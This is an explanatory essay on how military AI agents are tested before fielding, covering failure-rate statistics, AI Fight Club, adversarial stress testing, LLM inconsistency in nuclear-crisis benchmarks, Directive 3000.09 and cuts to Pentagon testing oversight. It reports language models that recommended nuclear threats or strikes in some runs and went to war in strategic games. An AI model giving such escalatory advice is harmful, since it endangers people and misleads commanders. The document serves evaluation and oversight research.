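If an agent fires on its own side in 1 per cent of missions, and missions are independent, its chance of completing 100 of them without doing so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which deals with AI that operates ordinary software, measures this kind of reliability with pass^k, the probability that *k* runs of the same task all succeed.

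### What the organiser has to record

Nobody can estimate the rate of a failure that the organiser did not log. For air combat, the log would need at least:

- shots at friendly or neutral aircraft, including those that missed;
- breaches of the rules, such as firing without permission or entering forbidden airspace;
- aircraft lost without enemy action, for example by flying into the ground or into each other;
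- dangerous commands that a safety system blocked;
- times when the agent froze, or carried on after an order to stop.

The organiser also needs to count the opportunities for each failure. If a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire in only 20 of the 1,000 fights, and the agent fires on it in ten of them, the agent attacks its own side in half the fights where it can. In the AlphaDogfight Trials each side had one aircraft, so even a perfect record would have been no evidence about friendly fire.

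Blocked commands belong in the log because the agent still tried to do something dangerous, and the block may not work next time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording them for AI agents in finance, along with the severity of each error and the time the agent took to get back to safety. It keeps these measures separate and has testers set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Both practices would suit a military contest, where a single combined score could let an agent offset firing on a friendly aircraft by shooting down two enemies.

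### The rule of three

Suppose the log shows no friendly fire at all. The true rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily fail to appear in a limited number of runs. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

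(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians know this as the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. To support a claim that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. If failures do occur, the requirement rises:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Runs needed to support "at most 1 in 10,000" |
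| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |

The tester has to set the number of runs in advance. Someone who adds more runs after each failure until the results look good enough will approve too many bad agents.

An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, the rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. Real flights cannot provide this many runs, since the X-62A's infrared tests included only three or four intercepts per flight.

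Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team recorded how often its agents flew below the minimum altitude, which counted as a crash. According to Pope and colleagues, agent 9b, which the team entered in the finals, lost 57 of its 300 selection fights, but none by flying too low. Agent 11b, the runner-up, lost three that way. By the rule of three, 9b's true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, the same rate 11b showed, so 9b's better record may have been luck.

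The rule assumes that the agent does not change between runs, that the tester notices every failure, and that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of conditions. The 300 selection fights probably reused 50 starting situations, so they provided somewhat less evidence than 300 independent fights would have.

### A month of tests at AI Fight Club

AI Fight Club appears to have far more runs than the rule requires. Lockheed Martin reports that its team ran 114 years' worth of tests in one month, which would have used up 18 million aircraft at an estimated cost of more than $540 trillion. That is about $30 million per aircraft. The total is several times the world's annual economic output, so it illustrates the number of aircraft rather than an actual saving.

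The company did not publish the number of matches, but it can be estimated from the other figures. If every test was a four-against-four battle like those at the event, and "expended" means shot down or crashed, a match could expend at most eight aircraft. Expending eighteen million aircraft would then take at least 2.25 million matches. If half the aircraft survived on average, there would have been 4.5 million matches.

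The duration of 114 years allows a rough check of the estimate. It works out to about 27 minutes per match for 2.25 million matches, or 13 minutes for 4.5 million. Either is a believable length for an air battle, so the estimate is at least consistent with the published figures.

If a single unchanged agent had fought 2.25 million matches without firing on its own side, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1 in 750,000. Lockheed Martin has made no such claim, and it has not published how many agents shared the matches, whether they were still learning, or how many failures of any kind occurred. If 100 versions had shared the matches equally, each would have fought 22,500. For a version that never fired on its own side, the upper limit would then be about 1 in 7,500, which is too high to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

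Even a very large total may include few matches of the kind a buyer cares about. If radio links failed in one of every 1,000 matches, there were 2,250 such matches, and a clean record in all of them would put an upper bound of about 1 in 750 on the agents' failure rate without radio. If the links never failed, the month's matches provide no direct evidence about what the agents do when they can't communicate with each other.

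Running more matches also doesn't correct errors in the simulator. For example, if the simulator always correctly identifies friendly aircraft for an agent, the agent will never shoot at one by mistake, however many matches it fights.

### Too many combinations

Testers call the share of possible conditions that their tests include coverage. If an organiser distinguishes six kinds of weather, ten kinds of terrain, 20 mixes of forces, eight kinds of damage and five states of the radio network, multiplying these gives 48,000 combinations. Spread evenly, 2.25 million matches would provide about 47 for each combination, and 47 matches without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. Running 30,000 matches for every combination would take 53 years at the pace of that month.

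Testers can run fewer tests if they can assume that similar conditions produce similar behaviour. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and describes several ways to choose a smaller set of conditions to test. One is to group conditions that should lead to the same behaviour and test one example from each group. Another is to concentrate on boundaries, such as a target at the edge of a missile's range, because software often goes wrong there.

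A combinatorial design includes every combination of a few factors at a time without including every combination of all of them. For three factors, four tests are enough to cover every pair of settings:

| Test | Storm | Jammed radio | Damaged radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two of the problems occur together in one of the tests. The saving increases with the number of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair. However, no test in the table has all three problems at once, so a failure that needs a storm, jamming and a damaged radar will go unnoticed.

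Software engineers accept this risk on the assumption that most faults involve only a few factors. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has confirmed this for agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own tools and sources. Grouping similar cases and testing only some from each group is also risky for such systems. In one of their imagined scenarios, a planning agent proposes to move a maintenance unit to a different support area and, an hour before the main attack, to move the unit protecting it. A test designer could easily file both moves under "unit reassignment" and test only the harmless one.

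The tester also has to know how often each condition will occur in service. Suppose an agent fails in 1 per cent of missions in fog and 0.01 per cent in clear air. Its overall failure rate is about 0.06 per cent if 5 per cent of missions are in fog, and about 0.31 per cent, five times as high, if 30 per cent are. Makers of self-driving cars deal with this by declaring the weather, roads and speeds a car is meant for and sampling test conditions from those. Richard and colleagues think a similar declaration could work for military command, but expect it to be harder to write because an enemy helps to determine the conditions.

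### Searching for rare failures

Testers can search deliberately for a rare failure instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance, and this can make a large difference. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system by simulating a car cutting in front of the truck and adding errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple textbook model of a driver crashed in 40 per cent of its runs. By the rule of three, the truck's collision rate under those errors was below about 1 in 670.

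Warner and colleagues then tried adaptive stress testing, in which a second AI learns by reinforcement learning to choose the errors. It loses points for every unlikely error, and many more if the run ends without a collision, especially if the truck stayed far from the car. It therefore learns to look for the most likely errors that still cause a crash. After 1,000 training runs, it caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 new runs.

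A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly keeps the error patterns that brought the truck closest to the car and trains a model to generate more like them. It caused collisions in only about 3 per cent of 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved more likely errors than those from adaptive stress testing, which tended to find the same sort of crash repeatedly. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the car, so the researchers attributed only the other five to its planning software.

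These percentages are not the truck's failure rate, because the search chose errors that were likely to cause a crash. They are compatible with the 2,000 clean runs, since a collision can be rare under random errors and still be easy to provoke deliberately. Engineers can use the searches to find what to fix, and the random runs to judge how often collisions happen under random errors. Those random errors were deliberately pessimistic about the truck's sensors, so even the limit of 1 in 670 is not an estimate for real roads.

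The same technique could test a combat agent by disturbing its radar tracks until it shoots at a friendly aircraft. This kind of search looks for unlucky disturbances that make the agent fail, so it doesn't need a clever opponent, unlike the adversarial policies that beat KataGo.

If testers want a rate as well as examples, they can use subset simulation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, becomes four steps of 1 in 10. For friendly fire, the steps could be progressively smaller distances between the agent's line of fire and a friendly aircraft. The tester runs 1,000 fights, keeps the closest tenth, starts 1,000 more from those situations, and repeats the process.

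In the ideal case, four rounds of 1,000 fights estimate the probability to within about 19 per cent (one standard error). Ordinary random testing would need about 280,000 fights for the same precision. In practice the reduction is smaller, because fights that start from the same situation resemble each other. The method also needs a good measure of how close a fight came to disaster. Distance to the line of fire would be useless for a failure that comes without warning, such as a software crash.

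A search inside a simulator may still find the wrong failures. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, note that failures in a cheap test system often don't occur in the real one, and that scenarios which look safe in it can be dangerous in reality. They propose to use both systems together:

1. Run many scenarios in the cheap system and a few in the real one.
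2. Train a model on the real results to predict how dangerous each untested scenario would be.
3. Adjust its predictions with the cheap results, giving these more weight where the two tend to rise and fall together. Where they are unrelated, the weight is zero.
4. Choose new scenarios that look dangerous and differ from those already tested, run them in the real system, and repeat until the budget runs out.

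For the same number of expensive tests, this method found up to twice as many failures as random choice and other search methods. The experiments covered driving, a robot arm and a four-legged robot, and in two of the four tasks the "real" system was a simulation, so the result is encouraging but not yet strong evidence for fighter aircraft. Still, it suggests that the millions of matches in a simulator like AI Fight Club's could help a test team decide which few dozen situations to fly.

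### A difference of one part in a million

The computer that runs an agent is also part of the test conditions. The same fight could end differently for Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent depending on which of two types of graphics processor it ran on. Even when the engineers used identical networks, inputs and surrounding software, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. Pope and colleagues did not confirm that rounding caused the difference.

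Such a small difference can matter because each command changes the situation the agent responds to next. A slightly different aileron setting produces a slightly different roll, which produces a slightly different next command, and this repeats 50 times a second. If every command enlarged the difference by 2 per cent, it would grow a millionfold in 14 seconds, and in a head-on pass that could easily decide the fight.

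The team solved this by cutting the numbers describing the state of the fight to six decimal places and the agent's commands to two, and by training the networks with these shortened numbers. Commands of 0.431276 and 0.431277 both become 0.43, so the aircraft does the same thing on either processor. Agent 9b used shortened numbers throughout.

Shortening the numbers can't remove the problem completely. Commands of 0.429999 and 0.430000 become 0.42 and 0.43, which makes the difference between them 10,000 times larger. If the commands are spread evenly over their range, this will happen to about one in 10,000. A full 300-second fight has 15,000 rounds with four commands each, so it would contain about six such cases. Most fights were much shorter and would contain fewer. The fix probably helped a good deal, but Pope and colleagues do not report how often the two processors disagreed before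 or after it.

Real sensors have errors far larger than one part in a million, so in flight an agent this sensitive will produce different results from almost identical situations. A tester can measure this sensitivity by repeating each starting position many times with tiny random changes and recording the share of wins and failures. Some of those runs should use the computer that the aircraft will carry, because a reliability figure from a data centre may not hold on different hardware.

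### Language models given the same crisis twice

Agents built on large language models have another source of variation, because the models usually choose their words partly at random. Richard and colleagues cite research in which answers varied considerably even under settings that users expected to remove the randomness.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test on military questions, used nuclear crises. It gave eight models every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer all five times for 43 per cent of these prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and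 a non-nuclear option in others.

| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to one prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The 43 per cent figure makes the models look more erratic than they are. A model that gave its most common answer to each question 85 per cent of the time would produce five matching answers only about 44 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options between runs, although an option's position had little effect on the escalation answers. Switching between nuclear and non-nuclear advice is a more serious inconsistency, because those answers differ in substance. Most of the nuclear answers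 were threats, though, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses.

Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one. Five matching answers also do not prove that a model is consistent, since a model that answered differently 45 per cent of the time would still give five matching answers in one case out of 20.

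A multiple-choice question is also much simpler than a battle or a campaign. An older study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024), used free-form answers. It asked five models for advice in a crisis over the Taiwan Strait, 20 times per simulation. The recommendations differed in meaning as well as wording, and some had almost nothing in common. Even with random word choice switched off, rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice. Newer models have replaced all five, so the study is better evidence that any evaluation should vary the wording of its prompts than it is of how consistent today's models are.

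In a long game, small differences build up much as they did in the dogfights. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance at each turn of making the same choice as in its previous run, it has only a 36 per cent chance of repeating all its choices over 20 turns. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that about five repeats do much to stabilise the results of ordinary question-and-answer tests, but argues that strategic games need more because each player also reacts to the other.

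Testers should compare how the games unfold as well as how they end. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency (whether an agent succeeds or fails each time) from trajectory consistency (whether it reaches that result in a similar way). An agent that wins all ten simulated crises has perfect outcome consistency even if it makes nuclear threats in only three of them.

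Averages over many games can be steady even when single games are not. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) compared four models, some of which were much more inclined to start wars than others. Changes to the rules shifted all four in the same direction, and when the game had a fixed number of periods, every model went to war every time. This fits Payne's finding that deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. Such consistent effects make these games useful for studying what drives escalation, but a commander who consults a model in one crisis gets a single answer instead of an average. On 42 per cent of the escalation prompts, DeepSeek's answer was nuclear in some of the five runs and not in others, so a commander could have received either.

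## Readiness for deployment: what else has to be shown

Even an agent that is strong, robust and reliable, and works well with real equipment, is only one part of what a commander deploys. The rest includes crews, orders, spare parts and a way to call off the operation, and a simulated contest tests very little of it.

### The argument from contest to fielding

After the first AI Fight Club event, Lockheed Martin wrote that the arena lets the company and its partners "quickly prove and deploy" their AI and give the armed forces "verified, validated solutions". For a win to justify deployment, an argument like this has to hold:

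1. The scenario is realistic, so the simulated fight resembles the ones the buyer expects.
2. The score tracks military value, so the agent with more points does more for its side.
3. The winner will behave the same way on real equipment.
4. A commander can therefore field it.

All three premises are open to doubt for AI Fight Club, because the scenario used aircraft designs from the 1970s and 1980s, the metrics are unpublished, and Lockheed Martin has released no comparison with flight data. Even if the premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without a fourth assumption, that nothing outside the agent can make the system fail. For example, an agent that flies perfectly is of little use if the crew hasn't been taught how to recall it. If a buyer gives each of these four assumptions an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per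 cent.

In engineering, verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, and validating it means checking that it does the job it is for. Millions of simulated matches can help verify an agent, for instance by showing that it never sends a command the aircraft cannot read, but validating it for combat requires evidence from outside the simulator.

Defenders of the contest can reasonably reply that it is a cheap early filter and that nobody meant it to be the last test. The same release fits this reading, since it says that lessons from the event will inform future design. On its rules page, Lockheed Martin goes further and promises that winning models will meet exacting Department of War standards, but it presents this as showing the "feasibility" of using them in future defence work and does not call them ready.

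An invented example shows how useful a filter can be. The Pentagon has 40 candidate agents, four of them worth fielding, and flight-testing each one costs $5 million. A contest passes 90 per cent of the good agents and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so on average 3.6 good agents and 7.2 bad ones go on to flight tests. The cost of flight-testing falls from $200 million to $54 million, and one in three of the agents tested is good instead of one in ten. The contest also rejects 0.4 good agents on average, which may be acceptable.

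An organiser who wanted a filter would send the best ten or so agents on to later tests, but AI Fight Club's published format concentrates on a single champion. In this example, two thirds of the agents that pass are still bad, so the defence works only if somebody runs those later tests well.

### What US rules require

In the United States, the main policy on those later tests is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to unarmed satellites like those in AI Fight Club's planned surveillance scenario.

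Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review, such as an operator-supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship. Uncrewed fighters that hunted enemy aircraft by themselves would normally need it. A coastal defence agent might be hard to classify, because the exemption is for "materiel" (equipment) targets, and a landing craft is equipment that carries soldiers.

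Before fielding, the officials have to verify a list of points, and a simulated contest could help with only a few of them:

| What the officials verify | What a contest between agents could contribute |
| --- | --- |
| Tests have assessed effectiveness, reliability and suitability in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Some evidence on effectiveness and reliability |
| Engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour | A little, if teams have to fix faults between rounds |
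| Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force | None, because nobody supervises the agents |
| Trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off | None |
| The system has protection against tampering and cyberattack, and someone monitors it for changes | None |
| Lawyers have completed a legal review | None, though match logs might help the lawyers |

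The directive requires developmental and operational tests for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from the senior review, however the Pentagon buys them. In developmental tests, engineers check whether the design meets its requirements while there is still time to change it. Operational tests come later and involve the intended users. The systems must work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", who are more like the attackers who studied KataGo than the entrants in an ordinary competition.

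In the legal review, lawyers check that a weapon complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. They need to know what it does near civilians and how a commander can limit its effects. They would learn little about this from a winner's score. A record of everything the agent attacked would be more useful, if the simulation contained something it was forbidden to attack.

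The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review, so even an urgent programme is supposed to have both.

The senior review has left little public record, so it is hard to judge how well it works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the whole directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats described this vagueness as deliberate, since the right level depends on the situation.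 That flexibility is reasonable in a policy covering everything from ship guns to drone swarms, but it leaves testers without a measurable standard.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the update was due by 3 September. No update seems to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

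The memorandum also orders agencies to write standard test methods for national security AI, and to plan an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". By that definition, a contest that uses only one scenario, announced in advance, provides almost no evidence of robustness.

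International negotiators have focused more on which weapons to ban than on how to test them. Just Security reports that the United Nations' New Agenda for Peace included the goal of a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed such weapons since 2016, but countries still disagree about how to define them. Under such a ban, fielding these weapons would be unlawful even if they had a perfect test record. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires many countries to review the legality of new weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol and conducts its reviews under its own policy.

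### Fewer testers and faster approvals

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and approves the operational test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop redundant functions and any not required by law, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

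Hegseth cut the Pentagon testing office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The cut looks smaller when measured in people instead of authorised posts. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff before the order, including 12 military members, and a planned 46 after it.

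The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one year. Some of those dropped had finished testing or been cancelled, so the fall exaggerates the loss of oversight. It is more worrying that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier", a fast route for new weapons. Its staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid operational tests. They also described a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. This shortage is serious for combat AI because a simulated contest may leave out jamming, and a later test would then have to cover it. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but did not report a confirmed case.

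Hegseth defended the changes as a way to get good weapons to the troops sooner, saying in a November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If drones are attacking a base tonight, for example, its defenders may be safer with an interceptor that works most of the time than with a better one next year. But a commander can make that choice sensibly only if someone has measured how often the interceptor works. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials accept that the cuts could speed up fielding but warn that they could remove critical independent oversight.

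Contests may soon count for more in buying decisions. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which is supposed to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its leaders wrote in October that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They added that nobody would declare new systems "ready on paper", because commanders must be able to use them in combat. MeriTalk's report does not mention AI Fight Club, and these competitions may involve real equipment. But if funding depends on the results, companies will have a strong reason to build systems that suit the scoring.

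National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one organisation for developmental testing and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A task force under pressure to deploy quickly has an incentive to judge its own test results favourably.

Hegseth has also shortened approvals for counter-drone weapons, which could matter for agents built for homeland defence. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he asked lawyers in a memo of 28 September to finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. He also told officials to reuse other organisations' test results and to give interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported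 a corrected version in November, so some details may have changed. Despite its emphasis on speed, the original memo does not count buying, testing or delivering a system as success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely.

### What the matches leave out

Nobody steers the forces during an AI Fight Club match, so the results don't show how well operators and commanders would supervise an agent. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an aircraft 500 feet from its opponent could destroy it in one second, so a supervisor who took three seconds to react could not have stopped a mistaken attack. Testers can measure supervision in a human-in-the-loop trial, in which real operators supervise the agent in a simulator and testers introduce faults without warning. The useful results are the share of faults that operators catch and how long they take to catch them, including when they are tired or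 watching several agents at once.

Such trials may become more important. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Rules of engagement are orders on when forces may shoot and at what. They can change during a campaign or even a mission, whereas a contest's scoring rule stays the same. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then look for individual tanks, which might not be the ones the brigade spotted.

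To test compliance in this case, testers could change the permitted area or the target list mid-mission and record whether the agent obeys, first in simulation and then in flight with simulated weapons. They could also test a rule already in Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

The published accounts of AI Fight Club's first event do not mention civilians or surrendering soldiers. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on either, but a simulation that omits them cannot penalise an agent for attacking them. Organisers could easily add civilian fishing boats to a coastal defence scenario. Surrender is harder to include because the agent has to recognise signals such as a white flag, which radar does not detect. Testing that ability requires a field trial with role-players, real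 cameras and no live weapons, in which lawyers help to choose the cases.

Tests also need realistic surroundings, because attacks on isolated bases provide no evidence of how an agent would act when a school is next to the target. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The article does not link the strike to AI.

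Allied forces use their own radios, identification signals and rules of engagement. An agent may recognise an American frigate correctly and still classify a Canadian one as unknown when its identification signal fails. A simulation in which every friendly unit is always labelled correctly would not reveal this error, but a multinational exercise with the allies' own equipment could, especially if the organisers switched off some signals on purpose.

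Maintenance and supply affect how many aircraft reach the fight. AI Fight Club gives each team four aircraft. If each real aircraft is fit to fly 70 per cent of the time, and breakdowns are independent, a unit that owns four will have all of them available only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). It would need eight for a 94 per cent chance of having at least four available. An agent that fights well only as a group of four might therefore be a poor choice for a small unit. The usual check is a suitability test, often part of an operational test, in which the unit runs the system for weeks with its own mechanics and normal supplies of spare parts.

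The agent will also change after the test, and the old version's results may not hold for the new one. The Department of Defense's directive requires further testing after such changes, and a new senior review if the algorithms differ substantially from those officials approved. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, so retesting has to be quick too.

The standard method is regression testing, which repeats old tests on the new version to find anything that has got worse. A simulated arena is well suited to this because it can replay thousands of old fights overnight. GAO has recommended a similar approach that uses digital twins (simulated counterparts of particular systems) to support repeated tests. Software written with the help of AI tools needs extra care. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified and require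 a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### People under time pressure

An experiment can include people and still compare them unfairly with AI. The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) show how much the comparison depends on the conditions people work in.

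For the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force software team brought AI tools for drafting courses of action. These are sequences of steps towards a commander's goal, such as moving aircraft to another base. The Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. The AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

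Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team in charge, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). They affected the two sides differently:

| | People | Best AI tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems | Outside their normal training | Also new |
| Briefing | About 20 pages of documents, much of which they forgot or misremembered | The same documents, which its developers had reworked into a form it could use |
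| Pressure | One hour, with deliberate stress | Unaffected by stress |
| Data | Unclassified substitutes for the data they normally use | The same substitutes |

One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The comparison is also between the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, and the human participants overall, at 48 per cent. Neither account gives results for the other tools, the number of plans, or the rule for deciding whether a plan was viable.

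The stress was reasonable, because war produces unfamiliar problems and leaves little time to solve them, and Ohlund wanted realistic conditions. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can help people in that position, but much weaker evidence about experienced planners working on a familiar task with their usual data. A follow-up could give one group of people a reorganised briefing and a day to study it, and give the tool the original spreadsheets. If the gap between the people and the tool shrank, preparation would explain part of the original gap.

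The task also left out much of the effect of weather, which had caused trouble in the second experiment, earlier that summer. In that experiment, an algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that not all the AI's options were workable. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. In the third experiment, the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The high score is therefore little evidence that the tools had learned to take clouds into account.

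The Department of War described the software's accuracy in the second experiment as on par with human performance. It said that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The gap between AI and people went from roughly zero to 49 points within months, but this does not measure how fast the tools improved, because the earlier task was to match weapons to targets and the later one was to draft broader plans.

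Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting options was only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. One participating officer called some of the AI's output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. To find out whether such a tool helps a headquarters, testers would need to follow whole plans through all 13 steps, with some staffs using the tool and others working without it.

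### Who should run contests, and what they should publish

Ideally, the organiser would have no stake in who wins or in whether the technology looks ready. Lockheed Martin, which organises AI Fight Club, has a stake in both. Government control would not solve the problem by itself, since a programme office wants its programme to survive and a task force wants something to deploy. A test organisation that neither builds nor fields the agents would be a better organiser, but DOT&E, the obvious model, now has far fewer people.

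A company could still supply the simulator. The independent referee would choose starting positions that no team had seen, run frozen copies of the agents on its own computers, and keep the score. The company's own agents could take part outside the rankings, because the company has had more time to learn the simulator's quirks. The test range in the White House memorandum might be a suitable place for this if it is built.

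There are good reasons to keep some results secret. DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website in 2026, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the official reason is that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable because details that are harmless separately can be useful to an adversary when combined. An opponent can also learn how to win directly from match records, as the Go expert who beat KataGo did.

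However, that reasoning does not justify removing everything. Some of the reports had been public for years, so adversaries have probably kept copies. Military Times notes that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued in a letter to Hegseth that publication helps get dangerous faults fixed before they injure or kill troops. Secrecy also protects companies whose products do badly and the officials who bought them.

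Organisers could publish the scoring rule, the number of teams and matches, the full table of results, the software versions, and counts of serious failures such as attacks on friendly forces. Very little of this would help an enemy. Organisers could share match logs and descriptions of particular weaknesses only with cleared testers, buyers and the team concerned. The public might learn, for example, that an agent lost its target in 12 of 100 trials, but not which kind of jamming caused it.

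AI Fight Club is probably secretive partly for commercial reasons, because small firms have good reason to fear losing customers after a public defeat. Publishing the results table with the teams labelled A to E would protect the firms and still let outsiders see how close the matches were.
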